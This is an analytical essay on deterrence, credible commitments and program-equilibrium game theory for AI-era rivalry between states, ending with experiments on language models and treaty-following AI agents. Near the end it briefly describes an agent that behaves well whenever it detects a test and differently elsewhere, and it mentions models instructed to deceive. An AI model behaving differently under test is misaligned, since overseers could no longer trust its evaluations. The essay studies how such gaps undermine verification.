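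Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a similar approach called Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on rival programs, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

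These strategies make threats of sabotage less credible in two ways. Better defenses reduce the chance that sabotage would succeed, and a state that could survive its rival's success has less to lose by leaving the rival alone. If both sides took these steps, that loss might fall from 100 to 50 and the chance of successful sabotage from 40 to 25 percent. Sabotage would then need a 60 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, so neither side would want to try it.

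Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could disarm the other. He concedes that a sharp threshold could change how both governments behave. Some of his measures also conflict. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, but China would be harder to reassure if it could see less of that infrastructure. Hardening a site that both sides know about would avoid most of this problem, though not the danger during construction.

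By contrast, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would extend MAIM by placing most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organization. Both the organization and each member state could monitor the work and stop it by cutting off access, using collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervening alone. The strategy concentrates the computers because algorithmic progress makes dispersed ones increasingly hard to police. By the proposal's estimates, a fixed stock of chips becomes roughly ten times more useful each year.

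An agreed shutdown inside a shared facility might have a 95 percent chance of success and only a 2 percent chance of starting a war. The threat would need just a 3 percent chance of success to be credible. It would be more reliable than any threat in the original MAIM proposal, but the leading states would have to give up much of their lead to create it, and the few shared facilities would be tempting targets for anyone outside the agreement.

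The proposal would start with countries that are not ahead, such as France and Britain, which could form a coalition and announce in advance what would make them intervene. They would gain by joining because they have little lead to give up. But their warnings to the United States or China would also have to be credible. A French threat to disrupt an American project probably would not be credible, because France would lose too much from a breach with the United States. The coalition would have to rely on persuasion until the United States or China joined.

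### How to recognize a failing threat

A threat loses force when a state keeps issuing warnings and does nothing after its rival ignores them. Delaney notes that China has given many "final warnings" with little consequence, so American officials might mistake a serious one for a bluff. Vague language also weakens a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that threatening sabotage over something as undefined as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, because nobody could tell when the condition had been met.

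Public promises of massive retaliation against sabotage are a more dangerous sign, although they can stabilize a rivalry by making sabotage too risky. If such a promise raised the chance of war from 20 to 40 percent, an attack would need a 60 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 30 percent. But if the other side has already staked its reputation on stopping the project, the two governments are in a game of chicken, since each has promised to act unless the other gives way. The credibility that MAIM needs would then make it harder for either side to back down.

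## Making promises that still hold after one side pulls ahead

The leading state could promise not to abuse its lead instead of relying on threats. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to attack. But a state that has become much stronger may later have reason to break its word, which is known as the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might overcome this problem. It defines restraint as not threatening other states' survival, even after AI has made that easy to do. Under this definition, the leading state could still build AI and grow richer.

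### Why promises weaken as power grows

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The first is the shift in power after a promise is made. A state making a promise today depends on trade and allies and has enemies who can retaliate, but the promise must still bind it after it has outgrown many of these constraints. For example, forfeiting $1 trillion would cost the United States roughly 3 percent of its annual output today, but 0.3 percent if AI multiplied that output tenfold.

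The second obstacle is the type shift, a change in the state's goals. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who sincerely promised restraint may change their minds once domination is within reach. No official has ever held that kind of power, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

Power seems to make promises less believable. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a representative sample of Americans a story about a confrontation with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint before. Respondents found China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable when it was more powerful. They found its assurances more believable when it had a record of restraint. Because the respondents were citizens reacting to a story, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than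 for its size among governments.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Promises of restraint are easy to make, so a state that wants others to believe its promise may attach a cost to it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts these costs by when the state incurs them and whether the amount depends on what it does later.

| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
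|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs, such as money spent on a gesture | Reducible costs, such as a deposit that the state recovers by keeping its word |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tied hands, such as a public pledge that would be damaging to break |

Patell and Guest test all four in a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It loses m by sending a signal. The rival then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If the rival waits, the leading state gains the power to dominate it. An aggressive state would gain V by using that power, a restrained one would gain nothing, and the rival would lose more from being dominated than from a war. For example, c could be 30, V 80 and the rival's loss from domination 100.

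Suppose the rival will attack unless the leading state pays a sunk cost. A restrained state would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would pay up to 110 because it would also keep its chance to dominate. An aggressive state would therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so the payment doesn't show the rival which type it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whether or not it keeps its word. Quek adds that a state may be able to stop paying installments, in which case it needs a second promise to support the first.

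Tied hands work differently because only a state that breaks its promise pays. An aggressive state would get 80 − m by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps its word if

m ≥ V.

With a penalty of 50, an aggressive state would still gain 30 by breaking the promise. With a penalty of 80 or more, both types keep it, so the rival never learns which type it faces but no longer needs to know. An aggressive state would refuse to sign, and so reveal itself, only if the penalty were at least V + c (110 here) and it dreaded leaving its advantage unused so much that it preferred a war now. This would be unusual.

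Real penalties for breaking a pledge are probably much too small to hold a state to it after that state pulls ahead. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state that dominated them would have little to fear from that. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered in peace, but Patell and Guest don't expect that loss to be enough to make it keep its promise.

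Reducible costs have to meet the same condition, but the state has already handed over the asset, so nobody else has to be willing to punish it. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. But resolve is the willingness to fight, and a troop movement that convincingly shows it may do nothing to show that a state would resist the temptation to dominate.

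### Devices that could bind a much stronger state

Patell and Guest describe several devices that might meet the condition, though they stress how speculative these are. In the first, a state places valuable assets with a third country and loses them if it attacks. Money is a poor choice because the third country would have to return it someday, and an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. AI chips would work better because their owner could use them remotely without ever taking them back. The United States, for example, could keep a large share of its chips in a country it doesn't control, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

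The leading state might also take its deposit back by force. If it has a chance f of doing so, the deposit has to be at least

V / (1 − f).

With V at 80, the deposit would have to be worth 80 if the state had no chance of recovering it by force, 160 if the chance, f, were 50 percent, and 800 if it were 90 percent. A state strong enough to dominate its rivals would presumably have a high f. The host could lower f by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment. But a host willing to destroy the chips might also use them as leverage in an unrelated quarrel.

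Other devices would limit the weapons themselves. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons built so that they can only defend. A modern version might fire only after detecting an enemy attack, or switch itself off on entering the rival's airspace. The rival would need to confirm that the limits were real and that nobody could remove them. Limited weapons would also have to make up enough of the arsenal that an attack with the rest would probably fail. The weapons would have to be impossible for either side to fool, because their owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

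Each side would also push for triggers that it secretly knew how to fake. A geographic limit is easier to agree on, since the weapon only has to detect its own location. The nearest precedent is the electronic lock on American nuclear weapons, which keeps individual officers and anyone else from using them without authorization but does not bind the government that holds the codes.

Under an automatic forfeit, sensors that detected a first strike by the leading state would cut power to its most important military datacenters, and nobody could overrule them. False alarms could happen by accident or be forged by an enemy. If there were a 2 percent chance of one each year, a state that always kept its promise would still have an 18 percent chance of losing those datacenters within ten years. Letting officials check each alarm would lower the risk but give an attacker time to disable the cutoff.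 The state could also build new datacenters without the cutoff.

The most complete commitment device would be for the leading state to build only AI systems that lacked the skills needed to dominate or reliably refused to use them. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and rivals would have to confirm both that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. An AI confined to ordinary research could still invent things that worked as weapons, or help design a successor without the limits. Engineers could try to make every system pass its limits on to the next, but this would also make mistakes in the AI's goals much harder to correct. Patell and Guest warn that somebody could use the same technique to lock in malicious goals.

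### How sure the rival has to be

These devices look hopeless if the rival is certain that it faces domination, but it probably won't be. Patell and Guest point to three things it might doubt, which are whether AI can bring such dominance at all, whether the leading state is on track to get it, and whether that state would abuse it. If domination would cost the rival 100 and attacking has an expected cost of 30, the rival attacks when

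P(dominance is possible) × P(the leading state is on track) × P(it would abuse dominance) × 100 > 30,

where each chance assumes the ones before it. The numbers below are illustrations.

| Dominance is possible | Leading state is on track | It would abuse dominance | Expected loss | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51 | Attack |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 26 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 | Wait |
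| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | Wait |

In the first row, a promise only has to bring the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse below about 47 percent for the rival to hold back. In the last row, the rival is certain the leading state would abuse its power, but it holds back because it doubts that the state will gain that power. The table assumes that an attack would succeed. As with sabotage, an attack that might fail averts less of the loss on average. If the chance of success were only even, the rival in the first row would wait without any promise.

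Promises can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if new rules opened secret AI weapons programs to more oversight, a rival might infer that the weapons are close. Suppose a new rule lowers the chance of abuse from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises the rival's estimate that the leading state is on track from 0.5 to 0.8. If the chance that dominance is possible stays at 0.8, the expected loss rises from 24 to 32, and a rule meant to reassure the rival provokes an attack.

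Boasting about AI also makes reassurance harder. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy declares that AI "will decide the future of military power", as CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* reports. A rival that took this literally would become more confident that dominance is possible. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He admits that governments have little influence here compared with companies, which attract investors by overselling it.

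The risk of a type shift adds up over time. Suppose the rival fully trusts the present government but thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that the government will turn aggressive for good. The chance that this has happened passes 30 percent in the seventh year. A rival that was sure dominance was coming would then attack unless it expected to catch up within six years. If it put each of the first two chances at 0.8, its trust would last twelve years. The promise only has to hold until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself, which is much easier than making it hold forever.

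### Adding up ordinary measures

Because the rival doesn't need certainty, several weak measures together might be enough. Patell and Guest suggest steps that the United States could take without new technology. Presidents could appoint officials with long records of respecting other states' sovereignty. The Pentagon could set public rules for changing the limits on its AI systems. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, which is similar to proposals for AI that follows treaties. Regular talks would help the government learn whether its assurances were working, since it might otherwise find out only when the rival attacked.

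Suppose each such measure cuts the remaining chance of abuse by a tenth. Starting from the first row of the table, five measures lower the chance of abuse from 0.8 to 0.47, and the expected loss is still just above 30. A sixth lowers it to 27, so the rival waits. This arithmetic treats the measures as independent, but a single hostile administration could undo all of them within months.

Laws are harder to undo than appointments, so Patell and Guest also propose giving Congress more control over first strikes. But existing laws have gaps. The War Powers Resolution limits military action without congressional approval to 60 days, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya was not "hostilities" and continued past the limit. For covert action, a president can restrict notice to eight members of Congress and renew the restriction after 180 days. A 2014 bill would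 have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A one-day attack by autonomous weapons could meet neither part of that definition.

Even a perfect law would bind only the president. If Congress came to want domination as well, it could repeal the law.

### How past promises have fared

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which preserved deterrence by limiting missile defenses so that both sides remained open to retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years, including about a decade after the two sides stopped being roughly equal. In 2002, with the Soviet Union gone and Russia much weaker, the United States used its right to leave after six months' notice. Even so, a treaty that lasted thirty years would be more than enough for a rival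 that expected to catch up in five.

In 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear program after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Eight years later, under a different president, American aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Cebul and colleagues cite this as a case where assurances worked but the United States arguably went back on them. A rival deciding today whether to trust an American promise could reasonably give the case a lot of weight, because it is a clear example of a type shift.

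When American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950, Mao became convinced that the United States was aggressive, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. Strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, according to *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's summary of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. Pauly attributes many of the failures to targets who expected punishment even if they complied. Steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise to hold back less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. A state that prepared to sabotage its rival's datacenters, as MAIM recommends, would weaken its own assurances in this way.

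The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained something close to an automatic forfeit. If a participant reported a serious violation by Iran, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions with a veto. This mechanism worked as designed in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany reported violations. But it bound only the weaker side. The United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. The agreement is therefore not a precedent for Patell and Guest's proposal, which requires the strongest party to accept such a mechanism.

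International institutions may help such promises hold, depending on how they work. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) distinguishes institutions that create commitments from those that states join as a costly signal. A state on its way to dominance would willingly accept the sunk cost of joining. Its membership would reassure a rival only if it would lose more by leaving or breaking the rules than it would gain from domination.

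### Keeping a balance or sharing the gains

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust the promises of a rival that has superintelligence, and that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use it peacefully. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. The historical record mostly supports Hendrycks and Khoja where dominance looks certain and lasting, because the rival then has to be at least 70 percent sure that the leading state will behave well for as long as its lead lasts. Their claim is too strong when the rival doubts that dominance is possible or expects to catch up soon. Mazarr, who favors formal pledges between the United States and China, also thinks the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to solve the problem.

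The alternative is to prevent any state from getting far enough ahead to need trusting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of assurance that secure features built into AI chips might support. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state keep its lead but rules out weapons that would threaten others, such as defenses that could defeat their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee limits the lead itself. States could cap the computing they use, though better algorithms would gradually make the cap less effective. They could also let each other switch off part of their computing, and the weaker side could use that power to demand slower progress or access to technology.

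The leading state will prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it gives up less that way. The state behind should prefer a balance and ask for it early. It can list the dangerous weapons it foresees today, but when new ones appear, it may be too weak to insist on adding them. Its bargaining power is greatest before the gap opens, but the leading state may then see the least need to make concessions.

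Sharing the gains from AI could help in two ways. The first is to make peace more attractive. Let P be the product of the three chances in the rival's test, and let G be what the rival would gain from shared medicines, technology or income as long as it held back and the leading state kept its word. The rival now attacks only when

100P − (1 − P)G > 30.

With P at 0.4, the rival attacks if it gets nothing but waits if G is 20, because the left side falls from 40 to 28. With all three chances at 0.8, G would have to be about 43, which is a very large share for one state to give another. A gift that the rival could keep after attacking would make no difference. Mueller therefore recommends ongoing benefits that depend on good behavior.

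The second way is to share the AI itself, which lowers the chance that anyone is on track to dominate. Aarne and Petrie describe a form of access in which the rival could run the leading models privately on its own chips but could not copy them or remove their safeguards. The leading state could not withdraw this access later. In the first row of the earlier table, cutting the second probability from 0.8 to 0.4 would lower the expected loss to 26.

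The two ideas conflict. The leading state wants to be able to stop the benefits if the rival misbehaves, while the rival wants benefits that continue even if the leading state changes its mind. Being able to cut them off would leave the rival dependent on the leading state's goodwill, but without that ability the leading state would permanently give up part of its lead. A neutral custodian could hold the models and cut off access only for violations that both sides had defined in advance, but it would need to be as independent as the host of a chip deposit. Mueller also points out that sharing technology makes a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

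He also considers deliberately leaving American AI facilities exposed to attack to reassure a rival. This would be difficult because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. Protecting the facilities conflicts with reassuring the rival, but some measures avoid this conflict. For example, better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack would discourage sabotage without making the rival less safe.

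### Signs that a promise is losing its force

The leading state may keep repeating its promise while removing whatever deters it from breaking that promise. It might move chips home from the country that holds them, build weapons outside the agreed limits, or stop briefing its legislature. A rival would learn more from any of these than from the next official statement, but if it has relied on the promise, it may have little time left when an attack could still work.

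Restraint needs to be reassessed after a change of government, even if every pledge remains in place. New officials who publicly defend the old limits to their own disadvantage give better evidence of restraint than officials who simply leave the limits in place.

A rival that complains about weak guarantees still thinks better ones could protect it. If it stops asking for them while its fears are unchanged, it may have decided that no promise would be enough.

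## Using AI systems to make and keep commitments

A leader who promises restraint can still break the promise, so a rival has to guess what that leader or a successor will do. A government could instead give the decision to a computer program and let its rival read the code. The rival could then work out in advance how the program would respond to restraint and to attack. If the government could not alter the program later, gaining power or changing leaders would not weaken the commitment.

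The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004. Each side submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before acting. In a program equilibrium, neither side would gain by switching to a different program while the other side's program stays the same. The examples below use illustrative payoffs of 5 for striking a restrained rival, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual attack, and 0 for being struck while holding back. If the game were played once without programs, both sides would strike and get 1 each.

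### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's simplest program refrains if the rival's program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. If both sides submit it, each gets 3. A government that submits anything else will be struck, so it can get at most 1. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and neither side can punish the other afterwards.

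The same method supports many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's folk theorem, under which programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. That minimum is 1 here. Programs could give both sides 3. They could also have the first side always refrain and the second strike 60 percent of the time, which would give the first 1.2 and the second 4.2. In 2010 Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two players in which each remains free to play without committing.

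In practice the exact-copy program is fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one side's code, which doesn't change how it runs, would make the two programs attack each other. Two governments could avoid this by writing the code into a treaty, but they would then have to install every later correction at the same moment.

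### Proving that the rival will refrain

A more robust program would check what the rival's code does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the rival's program will not strike it. If it finds a proof, it refrains from striking, and otherwise it strikes.

Each of these two programs seems to be waiting for the other, so it is not obvious what they would do. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, gives the answer. Let C be the statement "this program refrains when it meets its copy".

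1. If a proof of C exists, the program will find it and refrain, which makes C true.
2. Anyone can establish step 1 by reading the code, so the logical system the program uses can prove it too.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C.
4. A proof of C therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both refrain.

Each side gets 3. A program that would strike can't exploit this one, because there is no valid proof that the striking program will hold back, so both sides strike and get 1.

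A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch showed that the result still holds if the program considers only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed this with computer-checked proofs. It also shows what happens when a program that strikes unless it can prove its rival will hold back meets one that holds back unless it can prove its rival will attack. The first strikes and gets 5, while the second gets 0. A state whose program gives its rival the benefit of the doubt can therefore lose badly to one whose program doesn't.

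A suspicious program can also fail to recognize a peaceful rival. If the rival's program refrains from interfering only because its own search for a proof failed, the first program has to prove that the search failed, which may take a longer proof than it is allowed to consider. Duclaux and colleagues trace several undecided pairings to this problem, which depends on an open question in logic. Cooper and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

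### Copying a simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it refrains outright. Otherwise it runs the rival's program to see how that program would treat it, and does the same. When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, until one of them refrains outright. Each earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both sides refrain. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 9 if ε is 0.1.

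How small does ε have to be? A program that always strikes would meet restraint only when the ε case came up, so it would earn

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no better than 3 as long as ε is at most one-half. But a rival can do better by striking only occasionally. Suppose it strikes with a small probability d, chosen at random each time the program runs. In the real encounter it gains 2 whenever it strikes, since it gets 5 instead of 3. But its simulated self also strikes with probability d, and the other program copies this with probability 1 − ε. The rival then gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating this way doesn't pay if

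2d ≤ 3(1 − ε)d,

which means that ε can be at most one-third.

A fuller calculation confirms that one-third is the true limit. If the rival refrains with probability c, it earns

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

When ε is one-third or less, this is highest at c = 1, where it equals 3.

| ε | Earned by always striking | Most any program can earn | Simulations on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
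| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.13 | 1 |

In the report's notation, ε must not exceed either (R − P)/(T − P) or 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both limits are two-thirds, the figure given in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The second limit matters most for AI rivalry. If striking a restrained rival paid 6 or more instead of 5, no positive ε would work, so the program fails when the prize is a decisive strategic advantage.

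Cooper and colleagues offer a partial remedy in which all the programs draw on one shared list of random numbers, and each can detect and punish any program that uses a private source of randomness. Their version also works for three or more players. With three players, each simulation in the original program starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, so the simulations may never end unless ε is at least one-half.

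Rivals don't have to agree on a single design. Oesterheld shows that the proof-seeking program and the simulating program don't strike each other. But the exact-copy program strikes both, and they strike back.

### What a rival has to be able to check

All of this assumes that each side can read the other's code, that this code is the code that runs, and that nobody replaces it afterwards. Any of these assumptions could fail. By the earlier detection test, a government with these payoffs will run the program it shows its rival only if a secret switch has at most an even chance of going unnoticed. If a successful switch brought a decisive advantage worth 30, that chance would have to be below 7 percent. The difficulties with monitoring hardware apply here too.

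Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, only the equilibria of the ordinary game remain. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides then strike, however clever their programs are. They also tested cases of partial information, using eight simple programs and varying how much each could learn about which program it faced, measured as the share of uncertainty that the available information removed. When programs needed to be 80 percent sure before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a share of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

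The 0.48 figure applies only to those eight programs, and the sharpness of the jump depends on the answer to the open question about proof lengths. Even so, the experiment suggests that a small loss of access could end cooperation suddenly rather than gradually.

A lock on the code, like a promise, has to last until the rival catches up. If the code's owner had a 2 percent chance each month of finding a way around the lock, it would have a less than even chance of lasting three years.

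### Sharing a secret on conditions

Readable programs may also help when the obstacle to a deal is private information. Suppose a state has secretly found a flaw in its rival's air defenses that raises its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed stake by fighting. The rival, unaware of the flaw, offers an even split. The state expects 0.6 from fighting, so it prefers war. It could reveal the flaw to justify a larger share, but the rival would repair it and go back to offering half.

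Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied programs that disclose private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. The state's program could first confirm that the rival's program would use the secret only to set the terms of a deal. The two could then settle on 0.65 and 0.35, and both would do better than the 0.6 and 0.2 they would get from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under suitable conditions, such programs can reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

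The hard part is keeping the secret inside the rival's program, because the rival's engineers run the computer and its government would badly want to find and fix any hole in its air defenses. The same kind of program might be more useful for inspections, where it could report whether a datacenter had broken a limit without revealing anything else.

### Racing to commit first

Under the folk theorem, programs can sustain either a 3 to 3 split or a 4.2 to 1.2 split, so each side has a reason to commit first to the split it prefers and leave the other to adapt. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. If both sides rush, they may commit to demands that can't both be met.

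Suppose two states would split a stake evenly if neither bound itself. A state that binds itself first to demanding 0.65 gets it, because its rival prefers 0.35 to a war that would leave each with 0.3. If both bind themselves, war follows. Let u be the chance that the rival has already bound itself without this state knowing. Binding is the better choice when

(1 − u)(0.65 − 0.5) > u(0.35 − 0.3),

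or when u is below 75 percent. A state would therefore bind itself even if it thought the rival had probably done so already. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each binds itself 75 percent of the time and war breaks out 56 percent of the time. If war were worse and left each side with only 0.1, the threshold would fall to 37.5 percent and war would break out 14 percent of the time.

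This is a game of chicken, and letting rivals read each other's programs helps less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A program that reads its rival's demand and sensibly gives way encourages the rival to make large demands. Software also lets a government bind itself within minutes, before anyone has thought carefully about what the other side would accept. Automatic responses make any mistake harder to stop, as in a flash war.

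A state could write a program that refuses any demand above half, even if refusing leads to war. If both sides did this, neither would gain by racing. But they would need to agree on what counts as half, and rivals often disagree about what they are dividing.

### Making the collision less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested a partial answer called a safe Pareto improvement. Each government tells its program to bargain as it would have otherwise, but both agree to replace the worst outcome with something less destructive. If the programs' demands clashed, for example, both states might forfeit AI chips instead of going to war. However the bargaining goes, each side does at least as well as it would have without the agreement, so neither has to predict who would have won.

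The programs must be instructed to bargain as before, because otherwise the substitute can leave both sides worse off. In the example, suppose the substitute leaves each side with 0.34 instead of 0.3 when their demands clash. If the programs keep binding themselves 75 percent of the time, each side's average payoff rises from 0.39 to 0.41. If they respond to the milder penalty, they bind themselves 94 percent of the time and the average falls to 0.36. A government would therefore need to confirm that its rival's program treated the loss of chips as though it were a war.

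The two sides also have to choose among possible substitutes, and they may fight over that choice. Under certain assumptions about what players believe, each side can safely accept a guaranteed minimum equal to the least it would get from any efficient settlement. Here that minimum is 0.35 each, a little better than war. So the method limits the damage from a commitment race but doesn't remove the reason to race, and it doesn't help a state that expects to win outright.

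### Experiments with language models

Until recently people had to write such programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

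They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received its opponent's code. They told some copies only to maximize their score, told others to avoid deception as well, and let the rest deceive where it helped. The deceptive ones did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, while pure score-maximizers took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins. After the first round, the models read code less and reacted to past behavior instead. The results show that models from 2025 could handle short programs, but they are weak evidence that being able to read each other's code sustained cooperation.

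Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in plain English instead of code. A language model read both players' strategies and decided whether one player would share 60 units equally or take everything. Glass tested all 81 pairings of nine strategies. "Share only with those who would share with me" scored 59.1, always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models judged the same pairings and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of them.

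Glass also found that followers of two cooperative rules treated each other as enemies. One rule punished anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took advantage of the generous. When simulated populations evolved under strong selection, the first group came to dominate in about 80 percent of the starting mixtures and the second in about 20 percent. Two governments could likewise write sincere rules against aggression and still have programs that attacked each other.

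In the third experiment, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games in which a player can gain by cheating, with instructions to maximize their own points. In some versions, each model proposed a contract with payments attached to particular actions, or a mediator that would act for everyone who signed up, and the models then voted on the proposals. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved.

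| Arrangement | Even mix of the six models | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23 to 32 percent | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 percent | 99 percent |
| Mediator | 70 percent | 100 percent |
| Contract | 80 percent | 100 percent |

This is good evidence that self-interested models can find and accept binding deals. But the experimenters' software enforced every contract, and two nuclear powers would have no equivalent. The second-best result for states is probably the one for repeated play, which needed no enforcement, although no player in these games could end the game by winning outright.

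### AI that refuses to break a treaty

Governments are unlikely to submit a single program and let it act without further input. But they may come to rely on AI agents for much of their intelligence, cyber and military work, and they could build limits into those agents. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose agents that obey their government but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Two states could agree, for example, that their agents would not break into or attack each other's critical networks. The agents would then enforce the treaty themselves by refusing any official's order to violate it.

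Training a state's AI agents to follow the treaty would handle a change of leader better than a written promise does. It might also need less intrusive monitoring, because inspectors would check how the state had built its agents instead of watching everything the agents did. The proposal does not address agents that private companies deploy. A state could cheat by using a contractor's agents, or by keeping a few of its own that were never trained to follow the treaty.

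Agents would also have to agree on what the treaty meant. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider using the standard rules of treaty interpretation or setting up special bodies to settle disputes. The results from Glass's judges suggest that models would agree in most cases, but the five encounters on which the judges differed were all borderline. Hostile governments would probably argue over such cases and might look for loopholes that an agent would accept.

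Showing that an agent will keep its rule is harder than writing the rule. If an agent passes n independent tests without a violation, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its violation rate is below about

3 / n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the violation rate could still be one in 1,000, so an agent that made 10,000 relevant decisions a year could break the treaty ten times a year. After a million clean tests, the chance of any violation in a year would be at most about 3 percent. These limits assume that the tests resemble real situations. As Duclaux and colleagues note, an agent that can tell a test from a real situation can behave well in every test and differently elsewhere. Oesterheld's simulating program would fail for the same reason, because it relies on the rival's program not knowing whether it is in a simulation.

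Today's methods can prove how a short program will behave, but can give only statistical evidence about how a large model will. Duclaux and colleagues used AI agents to write most of their 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof in about two months, so proofs about short programs are becoming easier to produce. A state that wanted rivals to believe its commitment might write it into a short program that controlled what its AI agents could reach, such as network connections or weapons. Rivals could then check this program without having to understand the model, though they would still need to know that the agents had no way around it.

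### Signs that the commitment is failing

A government may start updating its program faster than its rival can inspect the changes. Even if each update is a harmless repair, the rival is then relying on code it hasn't read. Emergency exceptions are also worrying if the government alone decides what counts as an emergency, because the program no longer binds it when the commitment matters most.

A second danger is that work may shift to agents outside the agreement. If treaty-following agents handle fewer operations each year while the total grows, their perfect record becomes weaker evidence that the rivals are keeping the agreement.

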